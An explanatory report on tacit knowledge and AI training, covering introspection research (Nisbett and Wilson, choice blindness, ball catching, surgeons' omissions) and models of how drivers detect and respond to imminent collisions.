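# Learning from human skills that people cannot explain

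## Which tasks are these, and why do they matter for training AI?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words. Cyclists use it to keep their balance, and most people use it to tell from a friend's face that the friend is upset. Tacit knowledge is a practical problem for artificial intelligence (AI) because developers train AI models largely on what people write, choose and do. If people cannot explain how they do something well, part of the skill may never reach the training data.

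Driving is a simple example. A driver on a familiar street brakes, and only a moment later realises that a child has stepped out between parked cars. Afterwards the driver will probably say "I saw a child, so I braked", which puts the two events in the wrong order. An engineer trying to build the same reaction into a car would learn little from that answer.

People can adjust a hand movement before they report noticing the reason for it. In *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, Castiello (1991) asked people to grasp an object that sometimes jumped to a new position just as they began to reach, and to call out "Tah!" when they noticed the jump. The hand's movement had already changed by about 107 milliseconds after the jump, while the call came at 420 milliseconds. Some of that gap is the time it takes to produce a sound, so awareness probably came before the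 call. But people who called out without reaching were just as slow, so doing both at once did not cause the delay.

Something similar happens on footpaths. In *Failure to see money on a tree*, Hyman, Sarb and Wise-Swanson (2014) clipped dollar bills to a branch at head height over a campus path and watched 396 people pass. Everyone had to move their head to miss the branch, and only 12 people walked into it. Yet only about 18% stopped to look at the money or take it. A few of the others may have seen the money and kept walking, and some may have noticed it and immediately forgotten, so the experiment is only suggestive.

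People can explain some of their fast reactions. On the second lap of the 1950 Monaco Grand Prix, the racing driver Juan Manuel Fangio braked hard before a blind corner and stopped just short of a pile-up. Motor Sport's *The freak wave that wiped out half the grid* (2025) reprints his explanation. Fangio, whom others credited with a sixth sense, said that the crowd was a different colour because the spectators had turned their heads away from the race leader, and that he had seen a photograph of a similar crash the day before. Such explanations may be wrong, since the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people often misreport what influenced them.

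### What Polanyi meant

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote that there are things "we know but cannot tell". The better-known version, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from his later book *The Tacit Dimension*.

Polanyi argued that people cannot explain such skills because a skilled person attends to one thing while relying on many others. A cyclist attends to the road while relying on dozens of small muscular adjustments, and is aware of them only because the bicycle stays up. Attending to the parts of a skill disrupts the performance. For example, a batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. On this view, inspecting a skill interferes with it, so a better vocabulary would not be enough to explain it.

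Polanyi qualified his idea of tacit knowledge in two ways that matter for training a machine. First, people can be conscious of using a skill they cannot explain. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of the body but cannot state the principles that keep a skier upright. The driver who brakes before noticing the child lacks that kind of awareness, so a method that captures what the driver cannot explain may not help with what the skier cannot explain. Second, motion studies, in which an observer breaks a skilled movement into its elements, can reveal some of what a performer does but cannot describe. Polanyi thought such studies were always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the elements must still discover the knack of putting them together.

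### Explaining, demonstrating and labelling

"People can't explain it" often refers to several problems at once. A person may be unable to say how they do a task, to perform it when asked, or to sort cases reliably into right and wrong. People frequently have one of these problems without the others.

The operators of the gantry cranes that load container ships must control a load that swings on a rope, and the best of them outperform automatic controllers. According to the computer scientist Claude Sammut, they usually know what goals and sub-goals they are pursuing but cannot articulate the skill. They can still demonstrate it for a recording. *Using Machine Learning to Understand Operator's Skill*, a review of research on such control tasks, treats it as typical that operators can demonstrate a skill they cannot completely describe.

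Emergency braking is harder to demonstrate. A driver can demonstrate ordinary driving on request, but not a reaction to a real surprise, because a driver who knows that a dummy is about to roll into the road is doing a different task from one who doesn't. A sense of uncertainty is also hard to demonstrate, because it may involve no outward movement that a camera could record.

People take the ability to label for granted more readily than any other, and often they are right to. A witness who cannot describe a face precisely enough to rule out millions of other people may still pick it out of an identification parade. In *Out of the corner of the driver's eye*, a study of hazard perception by Huestegge and Böckler (2016), three driving instructors sorted photographs of traffic by how strongly each scene called for braking, and they needed no theory of hazards to do it. Forty drivers then pressed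 a key for each scene in which they would slow down. They pressed it for 89.6% of the scenes in the instructors' most dangerous group, 45.4% in the middle group and 15.1% in the least dangerous. The middle figure could mean that drivers disagreed with one another, or that they agreed about which scenes called for braking and which did not. Either way, the label "medium hazard" is not enough to decide whether a car should slow down.

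People can also give wrong labels for things they know how to recognise. Polanyi describes an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which were immediately followed by an electric shock. They came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong ones when asked. Labels can also depend on how a case is presented. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only from a film of him walking. Anyone who had collected labels from the photographs alone would have concluded that Fuchs did not know him.

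### What each kind of supervision asks of a person

People pass their skills to a model mainly by explaining the task, demonstrating it, labeling cases, or comparing outputs. At least for tacit skills, developers have tended to try each new method after the earlier ones gave disappointing results.

Early attempts to give computers human skills relied on explanations. In the 1970s and 1980s, the builders of expert systems, programs that followed hand-written if-then rules, interviewed specialists and tried to turn their answers into code. For this to work, a specialist had to know which facts drove a decision and state a rule that still worked when someone else applied it. Many specialists could not do that for their own best work, and the interviews became a notorious bottleneck.

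The economist David Autor named this difficulty Polanyi's paradox in a 2014 paper on employment. Computers had taken over routine clerical and production work, whose steps a programmer can write down. They had made less progress in professional jobs that require judgement and manual jobs that require adapting to cluttered, changing surroundings. Autor used the paradox to explain why employment grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale but shrank in the middle. The argument is strongest when a programmer has to spell out every step. A system that learns from examples doesn't need such instructions, so its success depends on whether the examples contain the skill.

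Researchers were testing that possibility well before Autor wrote. Around 1990, the AI pioneer Donald Michie, with Sammut and others, began recording what skilled people did and using a program to find the rules. An early task was balancing a simulated pole. Then, in *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Michie, Hurst and colleagues used records of people flying a simulated aircraft to teach an autopilot to take off, fly to a set altitude and distance, turn around and land. The approach became known as behavioural cloning, which now means training a model to output the action a human took in the same situation.

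A demonstration is a recorded human performance that serves as an example to copy. The person does not have to explain the skill, only do the task well while being recorded. But the recording must also capture whatever the person was responding to, and it must include the situations that matter. Bain and Sammut (2001) reported in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* that early clones, the programs built from pilots' demonstrations, worked but were brittle and hard to understand, even for their makers.

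Labels require less from the person than either of these, because the person only has to recognise the right answer for a given case, without performing the task or giving reasons. But the case has to be presented in a form that the person can judge, a requirement that the photographs of Fuchs's accomplice did not meet.

A preference comparison, in which a person judges which of two outputs is better, requires even less of the person. Developers use many such judgements to train a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer and scores another system's outputs during training. The judge may be unable to produce either output or say what a perfect one would look like, but must notice the difference that matters. For example, two clips of a car passing a parked van may look equally good to someone who has not noticed the child behind the van.

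### Right answers and right steps

However people supply the information, developers must also decide what to reward. Outcome supervision trains a model on whether its final answer or action is right, while process supervision trains it on the steps that lead there. In an arithmetic problem, outcome supervision checks the final number and process supervision checks each line of working.

Tacit knowledge would hardly be a problem if AI could always learn from outcomes, because a machine doesn't have to do a task the way people do. Go players cannot fully explain their moves, but the program AlphaGo still beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. It helped that the rules of Go determine who has won and that a program can play itself as often as needed. Driving is harder to learn this way because crashes are rare, people don't want to cause more of them to get data, and a trip without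 one may reflect luck. Social judgements may have no objective outcome at all, because the only check on whether a remark was hurtful is often another person's opinion.

When people cannot explain a skill, the obvious fallback is to copy their actions, but many different processes can produce the same action. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) warn in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for using neuroscience to make AI safer, that a model can imitate a human through shortcuts and then fail catastrophically in unfamiliar conditions. Their example of this kind of error is an image recognition system that labels a cow on sand as a camel because the background had been a good enough clue before. The trigger is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a model's training and those it meets in use. A model that copied a driver's braking could likewise brake correctly for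 the wrong reason, and its record on familiar roads would not reveal this.

Process supervision is meant to prevent such shortcuts. It has improved mathematical reasoning in language models, as Mineault and colleagues note, though good data on steps are tedious and expensive to collect. People can at least write down the steps in mathematics, whereas the driver in the opening example has none to write. For tacit skills, process supervision would therefore be the most helpful kind of supervision but also the hardest for people to give.

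### The roadmap's list

Mineault and colleagues hope recordings of brain activity might fill this gap. They name four kinds of task for which brain signals could be especially useful. This report's title refers to one of them, tasks where it is "hard for humans to explain or demonstrate how they've accomplished a task". Their examples are automatic responses such as avoiding accidents while driving, intuition about social interactions, emotional understanding, non-verbal cues, and metacognition, which is monitoring and controlling one's own thinking, including judging how likely one is to be right.

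The other tasks on the list are hard for different reasons. Moral judgement and long-term decisions are listed as difficult to label. People can talk about a moral dilemma for hours, but they have no agreed answer. Complex reasoning and multi-step planning are included because developers want the model to learn the process itself, even when a person can describe much of it. The remaining kind concerns hidden states such as intent, malice or sycophancy, and whether they match behaviour. In these cases, the person may know the answer but prefer not to give it. The driver who brakes in time, by contrast, is willing to talk, and nobody doubts that braking was right.

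The categories overlap. Mineault and colleagues list "complex emotions" among tasks that are hard to label and "emotional understanding" among those that are hard to explain, but many real judgements about feelings would belong in both. They also did not test whether people really fail at their examples, and the phrase "explain or demonstrate" groups together two inabilities that the crane operators show are separate. A 2026 paper, *Cognitive Dark Matter*, has since discussed the wider question of what human data leave out.

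The examples differ in what people cannot do. Ordinary driving is easy to demonstrate and hard to explain, but the emergencies that matter most are also hard to demonstrate. With social intuition, such as reading non-verbal cues and other people's feelings, most observers can offer a label ("she's annoyed") but struggle to give their reasons, and it is not always clear who could confirm the label. Metacognition fits the group least well, because someone who says "I'm about 70% sure" has already put the judgement into words, though they usually cannot describe how they arrived at 70%. Learning to repeat such numbers would not in itself teach a model when its own answers are doubtful.

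## How well can people report how they did something?

An introspective report is what a person says about the mental process behind their own act or judgement. Examples are "I braked because I saw a child" and "I gave her the job because she seemed clever". People rarely refuse to give such reports, so asking for one is the easiest way to find out how someone does something. Psychologists have argued for half a century about how much to trust these reports.

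Mineault and colleagues mainly cite *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) for their category of hard-to-explain tasks. The paper reviews earlier research and reports small experiments by the two psychologists. Polanyi had argued that people know more than they can tell. Nisbett and Wilson added that people sometimes describe mental events they never observed.

### Plausible reasons

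In one experiment, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. The pairs hinted at particular answers, as "ocean-moon" did at the brand Tide, and doubled the average frequency of those answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Some of them may have been right, because about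 half of these answers would have come up without the hint. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. But these reports matched the real influence poorly. For some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the pairs had probably swayed.

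Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked to explain a response report what they judge to be a plausible cause, rather than looking back at what happened in their minds. The best evidence for this came from an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, in which women read an application for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Comparing ratings across versions of the application showed the actual effects. A separate group, who had not read the application, guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

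The readers' reports about their intelligence ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects, but the outsiders' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. For the other ratings, the readers' reports were inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the outsiders did no better. Both groups seemed to be using the same common-sense theories, which happened to be right about intelligence because most people know that good grades suggest it.

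Nisbett and Wilson argued that a person's accurate report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than what an outside observer could guess from a general description of the situation. This test matters when collecting explanations to train a model, because an explanation that an outsider could have guessed adds little to the data.

The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, though they were bad at predicting which these were. The stocking shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The results also do not rule out that people could report accurately under other conditions, for example if someone interrupted them during a decision or coached them beforehand. A later reanalysis of the job-application data with different statistics found evidence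 that the readers had some access to what had influenced them.

In a 2014 review of unconscious influences on decisions, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks made the broader objection that, for a test to be fair, researchers must ask people promptly about the information they actually used and give them a sensitive enough way to show what they know. Many famous experiments fail to meet at least one of these requirements. The shoppers, for instance, probably examined the stockings from left to right and favoured a later pair if it seemed at least as good as the one before. In that case, "it seemed the best quality" is a fair description of the comparison they made. Position affected their choice only by determining which pair they examined last, and they had no particular reason to think of that.

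### Defending the wrong photograph

Nisbett and Wilson mostly compared groups, so they could rarely prove that any one person's explanation was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to solve this problem. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

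Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time. Including switches they reported noticing only afterwards, the figure was no more than 26%. They noticed somewhat more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the faces were less similar. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

Most people explained a choice they had not made. Their explanations were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as the ones they gave for their real choices. Some praised a feature that only the face they had rejected had, so it cannot have been the reason for their choice. Others gave a reason that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the woman in the swapped photograph was solemn. These people were apparently giving their real reason, even though they had not noticed the switch.

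Embarrassment does not seem to explain the result. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out people being afraid to say something odd was going on. In a later thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people still missed false feedback when told to look for it. The effect also extends beyond photographs to taste and smell. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall (2010) reported that people tasting jam and smelling tea detected no more than a third of switches overall, and no more than half even for switches between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

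Choice blindness may have as much to do with memory as with self-knowledge, because someone who has forgotten which face they picked can hardly explain why they picked it. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment but added an interview for one of each person's three switched choices. They handed over the photograph face down, and before the person could turn it over, an interviewer guided them back to the moment of choosing and asked what they had been seeing, hearing and feeling. People then detected 80% of the switches, but without the interview they did about as badly as the original participants.

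Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people can become aware of their own decision processes if someone helps them. The experiment can't establish this, because the interview also gave people time to fix the chosen face in memory before they saw the wrong one, and a person can remember which face they chose without knowing why. But the result suggests that people can tell a patient interviewer more than they say in response to a quick "why did you choose her?"

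### How catchers watch the ball

Motor skills offer a cleaner test of what people can report when researchers know what information the skill depends on. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010) chose ball catching for this reason in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*. They studied only balls that come straight towards the catcher, who has to decide whether to run forwards, run backwards or stay put.

The decision depends on the angle between the catcher's line of sight to the ball and the horizontal. Suppose that the ball leaves the thrower's hand at the height of the catcher's eyes and will reach those eyes after a flight of *T* seconds. Ignoring air resistance, its height above eye level after *t* seconds is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its remaining horizontal distance is *v*(*T* − *t*), where *v* is its horizontal speed. The tangent of the gaze angle is the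 height divided by the distance, so *T* − *t* cancels out:

tan(gaze angle) = *gt* / 2*v*

The tangent therefore grows at a constant rate. The angle itself keeps rising, more and more slowly, until the ball arrives, even though the ball spends half the flight falling. The gaze rises and then drops if the ball will land short, and rises faster and faster towards the end if the ball will go over the catcher's head. Air resistance changes the numbers but not these patterns.

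A catcher can use this without working out where the ball will land. If the gaze angle starts to drop, the catcher should run forwards faster, and if it starts to rise at an increasing rate, the catcher should move back. Someone who keeps the angle rising at a decreasing rate will reach the right place at the same time as the ball. Films show that people catching a ball run this way, and the theory accounts for 99% of the variation in the data.

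Reed and colleagues first asked 18 people who considered themselves good at ball games how they knew which way to run. Only one, a physics graduate student, mentioned the angle of gaze, while trying to work out the answer from first principles, and got it wrong. Some of the others credited "experience". The rest said they judged from the highest point of the ball's flight. They cannot have done this, because people start running before the ball reaches that point, and nothing they see marks the moment when it does.

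In a second experiment, Reed and colleagues explained the angle of gaze to students and asked how it would change during five kinds of throw. The students scored up to 98% for some throws, but only 28% for a ball caught at eye level. Most thought their gaze would go up and then down, presumably because the ball does. They were as confident about this as about their correct answers, and regular players did no better than people who rarely played.

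The third experiment tested whether students could recognise the right answer even if they could not produce it. This was partly a response to the kind of objection that Shanks and a colleague had raised in 1994. Nine students caught balls while paying attention to their gaze, then immediately chose from seven descriptions of how it had moved. For the catch closest to eye level, only one picked the correct description. Six said their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two said it had dropped sharply at the end. Video showed that everyone's gaze had risen all the way.

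Nine people is a small sample, and the six were close, since the rise does slow down. The way the experimenters asked also made some difference. Across all the eye-level catches, choosing from a list straight after a catch gave somewhat better scores than describing an imagined catch (53% against 28%). But a catcher who ran so that their gaze rose and then fell would never catch the ball. These students could catch, so the theory they confidently described did not guide their running.

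A machine can find the same rule without any explanation. In earlier work, McLeod and a colleague fed the changing gaze angle into simulated neural networks and repeatedly bred from those that got closest to the ball. After about 50 generations, the networks ran so that the angle rose at a decreasing rate, as people do. Reed and colleagues suggest that in people, too, the rule exists only as the strengths of connections between neurons, which nobody can put into words.

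### What experts leave out

Surgeons have a professional duty to explain their skills, because they train their successors. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons demonstrating a colonoscopy to trainees. All three had a reputation as outstanding teachers and were told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Sullivan then interviewed them using cognitive task analysis, which takes an expert through a task and asks about each decision along the way. She used the interviews to build checklists of the essential steps and decisions.

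The surgeons mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps while teaching, but explained how to carry out only 26% to 50% of them. They described 25% to 43% of the decisions, such as how hard they could push without causing harm.

Experts did about as badly with a cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure in which a surgeon opens the airway through the front of the neck. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) found that three experts teaching it left out an average of 73% of the decisions and 51% of the actions, and explained how to do an action only 13% of the time. Across both procedures, experts omitted roughly 57% to 75% of the decisions.

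These figures come from six surgeons, and a surgeon who omits a step may still be able to describe it. Some items on the colonoscopy checklist, such as obtaining informed consent, are hardly tacit knowledge, and a teacher may skip them because they are obvious. More importantly, Sullivan and colleagues built their checklists from interviews with the same surgeons, so the surgeons could describe those steps when asked the right questions. For the cricothyrotomy, prompting raised the share of steps that experts described from 44% to 66%, which still left about a third of the list unmentioned.

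The extra detail seems useful. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to a standard cricothyrotomy lesson or one based on interviews with six experts. When they performed the procedure on a model, the interview-based group averaged 17.75 out of 19 and the standard group averaged 15.14. The comparison slightly favors the interview-based lesson because the scoring checklist came from the same interviews and the instructor was one of the experts interviewed. The method is also slow, and Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing one hour of expertise takes 30 to 35 hours of work.

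### When people report accurately

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the best-known defence of verbal reports in 1980. They argued that people can report the thoughts they are attending to, as long as those thoughts are still in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 6 in their head can say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two" as they go, and the words will follow the calculation closely. Putting a mental image into words takes longer but doesn't necessarily change what the person does next. Asking people for reasons is riskier because they have to come up with something that was not part of the task, which can change their thinking.

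Thinking aloud is most trustworthy when people speak during the task and say only what passes through their minds. A report given immediately after a short task can also work. Ericsson and Simon did not expect these reports to be complete, because with practice people stop attending to the intermediate steps, which then never reach short-term memory and so can't be reported. An accurate transcript can therefore omit what makes the person good at the task.

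On this view, Nisbett and Wilson got poor answers partly because they asked questions like "Why did you choose that pair?", which come after the event and invite people to theorize. The surgeons are harder to explain this way, because they were talking as they worked. But they were explaining the procedure to a trainee as well as voicing their thoughts, and much of what they left out may have been so familiar that they no longer thought about it.

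The strongest recent evidence for accurate introspection concerns everyday choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave each participant 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, which differed in nine listed attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. Participants then said how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices.

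People's reports of how much weight they gave each attribute were often very good. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations for everyone else were still 0.75 and 0.82. When Morris and colleagues described the home experiments to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of only 0.44 on average. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had weighed them all or taken a shortcut. Between 35% and 47% got this completely right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

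Morris and colleagues also applied the test that Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to work out the weights. These observers had far more information than Nisbett and Bellows's outsiders, but they did clearly worse than the people who had made the choices. Their average correlations were 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films.

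People could beat observers in this way without seeing their own decision process directly. *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, an essay from the National Humanities Center (2011), describes a theory on which people interpret their own minds much as they interpret other people's, but with extra evidence, such as inner speech and mental images. Someone who has thought "too much traffic" thirty times in a row has a good clue to what mattered to their decision. For training an AI model, it matters little whether people observe or infer their reasons, as long as their reports are accurate and tell the developers something new.

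These results are compatible with the stocking experiment, because the two experiments tested different things. Morris and colleagues listed the attributes for people and told them at the start to notice how they were choosing, then asked how much they had cared about each attribute. Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that people had no reason to consider. Even with listed attributes, accuracy may depend on the kind of choice. In a student thesis on food choices, Farber (2026) found that only 12.9% of 471 people correctly ranked first the attribute that appeared to matter most in their choices, barely better than picking one of the nine attributes at random. But some of the mismatch may be noise, because each person made only 27 choices, which is not many for estimating nine preferences.

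### Access, vocabulary or memory?

People report best on slow, step-by-step thinking that holds their attention long enough for them to remember it, such as mental arithmetic or comparing two flats on size and rent. They report worst on fast control of movement, on how a memory or an idea came to them, and on influences that do not seem relevant to them. Many skills involve both kinds of process. For example, a surgeon can explain when to take a biopsy but may have little to say about how to steer the instrument round a bend.

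People sometimes fail to report what they did because they have trouble remembering it. The surgeons could supply many missing steps when an interviewer prompted them, and people in the choice-blindness experiment did much better when they went back over the choice before seeing the photograph. Asking sooner and asking about specific moments should help in such cases.

People sometimes cannot explain how they did something because they lack the words. Nisbett and Wilson noted that people have few words for posture, gaze or tone of voice, and so may overlook these when explaining why they dislike someone. A surgeon may likewise know how hard to push but be able to describe it only as "not too hard". People who lack the words may still be able to demonstrate the skill or pick out the right example.

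The ball catchers made mistakes because the signal that guided their running was not available to them to report. Poor memory or a lack of words doesn't explain the mistakes, since they had made the catch seconds earlier, had been told what to attend to, and had the correct description on the list in front of them. Better interviews are unlikely to recover such knowledge, so a machine would have to learn it from people's movements or, like the simulated networks, from practice.

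In a real set of explanations, it can be hard to tell which of these limits applies, or whether a given report is accurate. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. The students were as sure of their wrong answers about gaze as of their right ones, and people defended a photograph they hadn't chosen as firmly as one they had. A developer who kept only the most confident explanations might not keep the true ones.

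## What does a driver do in the seconds before a possible crash?

To avoid a crash, a driver has to notice the danger, judge how urgent it is, choose between braking and steering, and keep correcting until the danger has passed. This often takes only a second or two. Drivers can say little about how they do it, so researchers have had to work it out from simulator experiments, recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, and computer models built to reproduce what drivers did.

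### Seeing how much time is left

As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image on the driver's eye grows, which researchers call looming. Looming guides braking much as the angle of gaze guides catching a ball, because it lets a driver judge the time left before a collision without knowing the obstacle's size, its distance or the speed of approach.

Suppose that a stationary car of width *w* is a distance *d* ahead, and the driver approaches it at speed *v*. Unless the car is very close, it takes up an angle of about *w*/*d* radians in the driver's view, and this angle grows at a rate of about *wv*/*d*². Dividing the angle by its rate of growth cancels out the width and leaves the time to contact:

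time to contact = angle / rate of growth = *d* / *v*

If the car ahead is 1.8 m wide and 20 m away, and the driver approaches at 10 m/s (36 km/h), the angle is about 0.09 radians, or 5 degrees. It grows by 0.045 radians per second, so contact is 2 seconds away. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², the driver needs *v*²/2*a* = 6.25 m to stop. That leaves 13.75 m, so the driver must start braking within about 1.4 seconds.

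Looming is much harder to see from far away. If the car ahead is 80 m away and the gap is closing at 2 m/s, its image grows 80 times more slowly than in the example. A driver on a motorway may therefore take a while to notice that the traffic in front has begun to slow. The formula is only exact when the closing speed is constant, so it overestimates the time left when the car in front is still braking.

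### Why drivers have no fixed reaction time

Safety researchers used to treat reaction time as a property of the driver. In an influential 2000 paper, Marc Green proposed reaction times of about 0.7 seconds for an event the driver expects, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected one and 1.5 seconds for a sudden intrusion into the driver's path.

Drivers react faster when they have less time. Engström, Liu and colleagues, in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, describe experiments in which the car in front braked. Average reaction times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the two cars explained 88% of the variation between studies. It can also be hard to decide when to start measuring reaction time, since drivers see a tollbooth, for example, long before they have any reason to brake for it.

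In 2014, the traffic researcher Gustav Markkula proposed that drivers brake once they have accumulated enough evidence that they need to. In a simple version of such a model, the evidence *E* starts at zero and changes in each short interval *dt* by

*dE* = *k* × looming × *dt* + noise

The driver brakes when *E* reaches a boundary *B*. The constant *k* sets how strongly looming counts, and the noise explains why the same driver reacts faster some times than others.

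This model makes different predictions from one in which drivers brake as soon as looming reaches a certain level. Suppose looming starts at zero and increases steadily by *r* each second. Ignoring noise, the evidence after *t* seconds is ½*krt*², so the driver brakes after √(2*B*/*kr*) seconds. If looming increases four times as fast, the driver brakes in half the time under this model, but in a quarter of the time under a simple threshold.

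*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 papers that used accumulation models for drivers and pedestrians. These models usually explained the timing of braking better than a fixed delay or threshold did. But in one braking study, an ordinary statistical regression outperformed the accumulation model, so a good fit does not prove that drivers' brains work this way. Results for brake lights were also mixed, since they affected the fit of one model but made no measurable contribution to another.

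The evidence from real crashes is weaker. Markkula's original model matched drivers' braking behind a slowing car but braked too early behind a stationary one. In 2016, Markkula and colleagues found that drivers in real rear-end conflicts braked in response to looming, not after a fixed delay, but they compared this with the accumulation model only informally. A model that Svärd and colleagues tuned by hand in 2017 braked later than real drivers did in near-crashes.

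In 2021, Svärd's team found that their model fit crashes and near-crashes better when they assumed that drivers still pick up some looming (the apparent growth of the vehicle ahead) while looking away from the road. A driver who looks up from a phone and brakes almost at once may therefore have begun reacting before looking up, though the driver would probably say otherwise. However, the model's settings came from only 13 real events, according to *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (2024), which reused the model.

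Most of the papers that Bontje and colleagues reviewed did not test their models on new data. Twenty-three of the 28 papers share an author with the review, so the field would benefit from tests by other researchers.

### Reacting to what should not be happening

Whether looming prompts a driver to make an emergency stop also depends on what the driver expects. When the traffic light ahead is red, the driver expects the car in front to slow down and may already be slowing too. The same looming on an open road would be alarming.

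Engström and colleagues therefore base their account on surprise. They work at Waymo, which develops self-driving cars and wants a human standard to compare them with. In their account, a driver starts with a belief about what will happen next and revises it as evidence comes in. One measure of surprise is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the driver had given to what they now see. Seeing the car in front brake has a surprise of 0.7 if the driver thought there was a 50% chance it would, and 4.6 if the driver thought there was a 1% chance. The driver acts when enough surprise has built up to overturn the original belief.

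This also helps with deciding when to start measuring reaction time. For example, a car approaching from a side road at a steady speed may be in view for some time without any sudden change, but at some point it is too close to stop comfortably at the junction. The reaction time starts when the other car first does something the driver did not expect.

In the simpler version of the method, people watch recordings of conflicts and mark when the surprising evidence begins. Engström and colleagues found that drivers took longer to react when this evidence built up more slowly, which a fixed reaction time cannot explain. They also built an accumulation model but, as Bontje and colleagues point out, fitted it only to reaction times from their regression, not directly to drivers' reaction times. The method also relies on annotators to recognise what would surprise a driver, so it uses people's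 tacit knowledge of traffic without explaining it.

### Braking, steering or waiting

Whether to brake or steer depends partly on speed. Stopping distance rises with the square of speed, but the distance needed to swerve rises only in proportion to speed, because moving sideways takes roughly the same time at any speed. Suppose a car can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², and must move 2 m sideways to miss an obstacle. At 10 m/s, it needs about 6 m to stop and 9 m to swerve. At 25 m/s, it needs about 39 m to stop but only 22 m to swerve.

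*Understanding Driver Cognition and Decision-Making Behaviors in High-Risk Scenarios* (2025) uses an accumulation model to describe how drivers respond in an emergency when the car ahead brakes. In the model, drivers first judge whether they can slow down in time, and they steer if they cannot. Drivers made both decisions sooner at higher speeds, especially the decision to brake.

The choice is harder when the other driver's next move is uncertain. Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Looking for an out*, put people in a simulator where an oncoming car suddenly steered towards their lane. The researchers varied the car's path but kept the time to collision the same, with 21 or 22 people facing each version. Most people escaped into the opposite lane when the car cut steeply across theirs, and they usually passed on the side nearer the edge of the road when it came only partly into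 their lane. Most people crashed when the car took a path between these two and headed straight at them, apparently because neither side looked safe.

Drivers in this experiment typically reacted 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the other car began to turn. They may have had good reason to wait, because the other driver could have steered back and hit anyone who swerved early. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) also describes reactions to head-on conflicts as a sequence of stimulus, waiting and response. Someone labelling a recording could easily mistake the waiting for inattention.

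### A model of the whole manoeuvre

Most models cover only one part of the response, such as when the driver brakes. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, tried to model all of it. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience on which living things act so as to observe what they expect and prefer. A driver prefers to keep moving, stay in lane and not hit anything. The simulated driver compares plans by a quantity called expected free energy:

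expected free energy = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value)

A plan has high pragmatic value when it is expected to lead to what the driver prefers, and high epistemic value when it is expected to provide useful information. The simulated driver looks for the plan with the lowest expected free energy.

At each moment, the simulated driver estimates the other car's movement from its image, but cannot detect the image growing if it grows too slowly. It then predicts several ways the other car might move, giving more weight to those that follow the rules of the road. If the driver's own plan no longer fits these predictions, surprise accumulates. Once enough surprise has built up, the driver considers a limited number of new plans and picks the best one.

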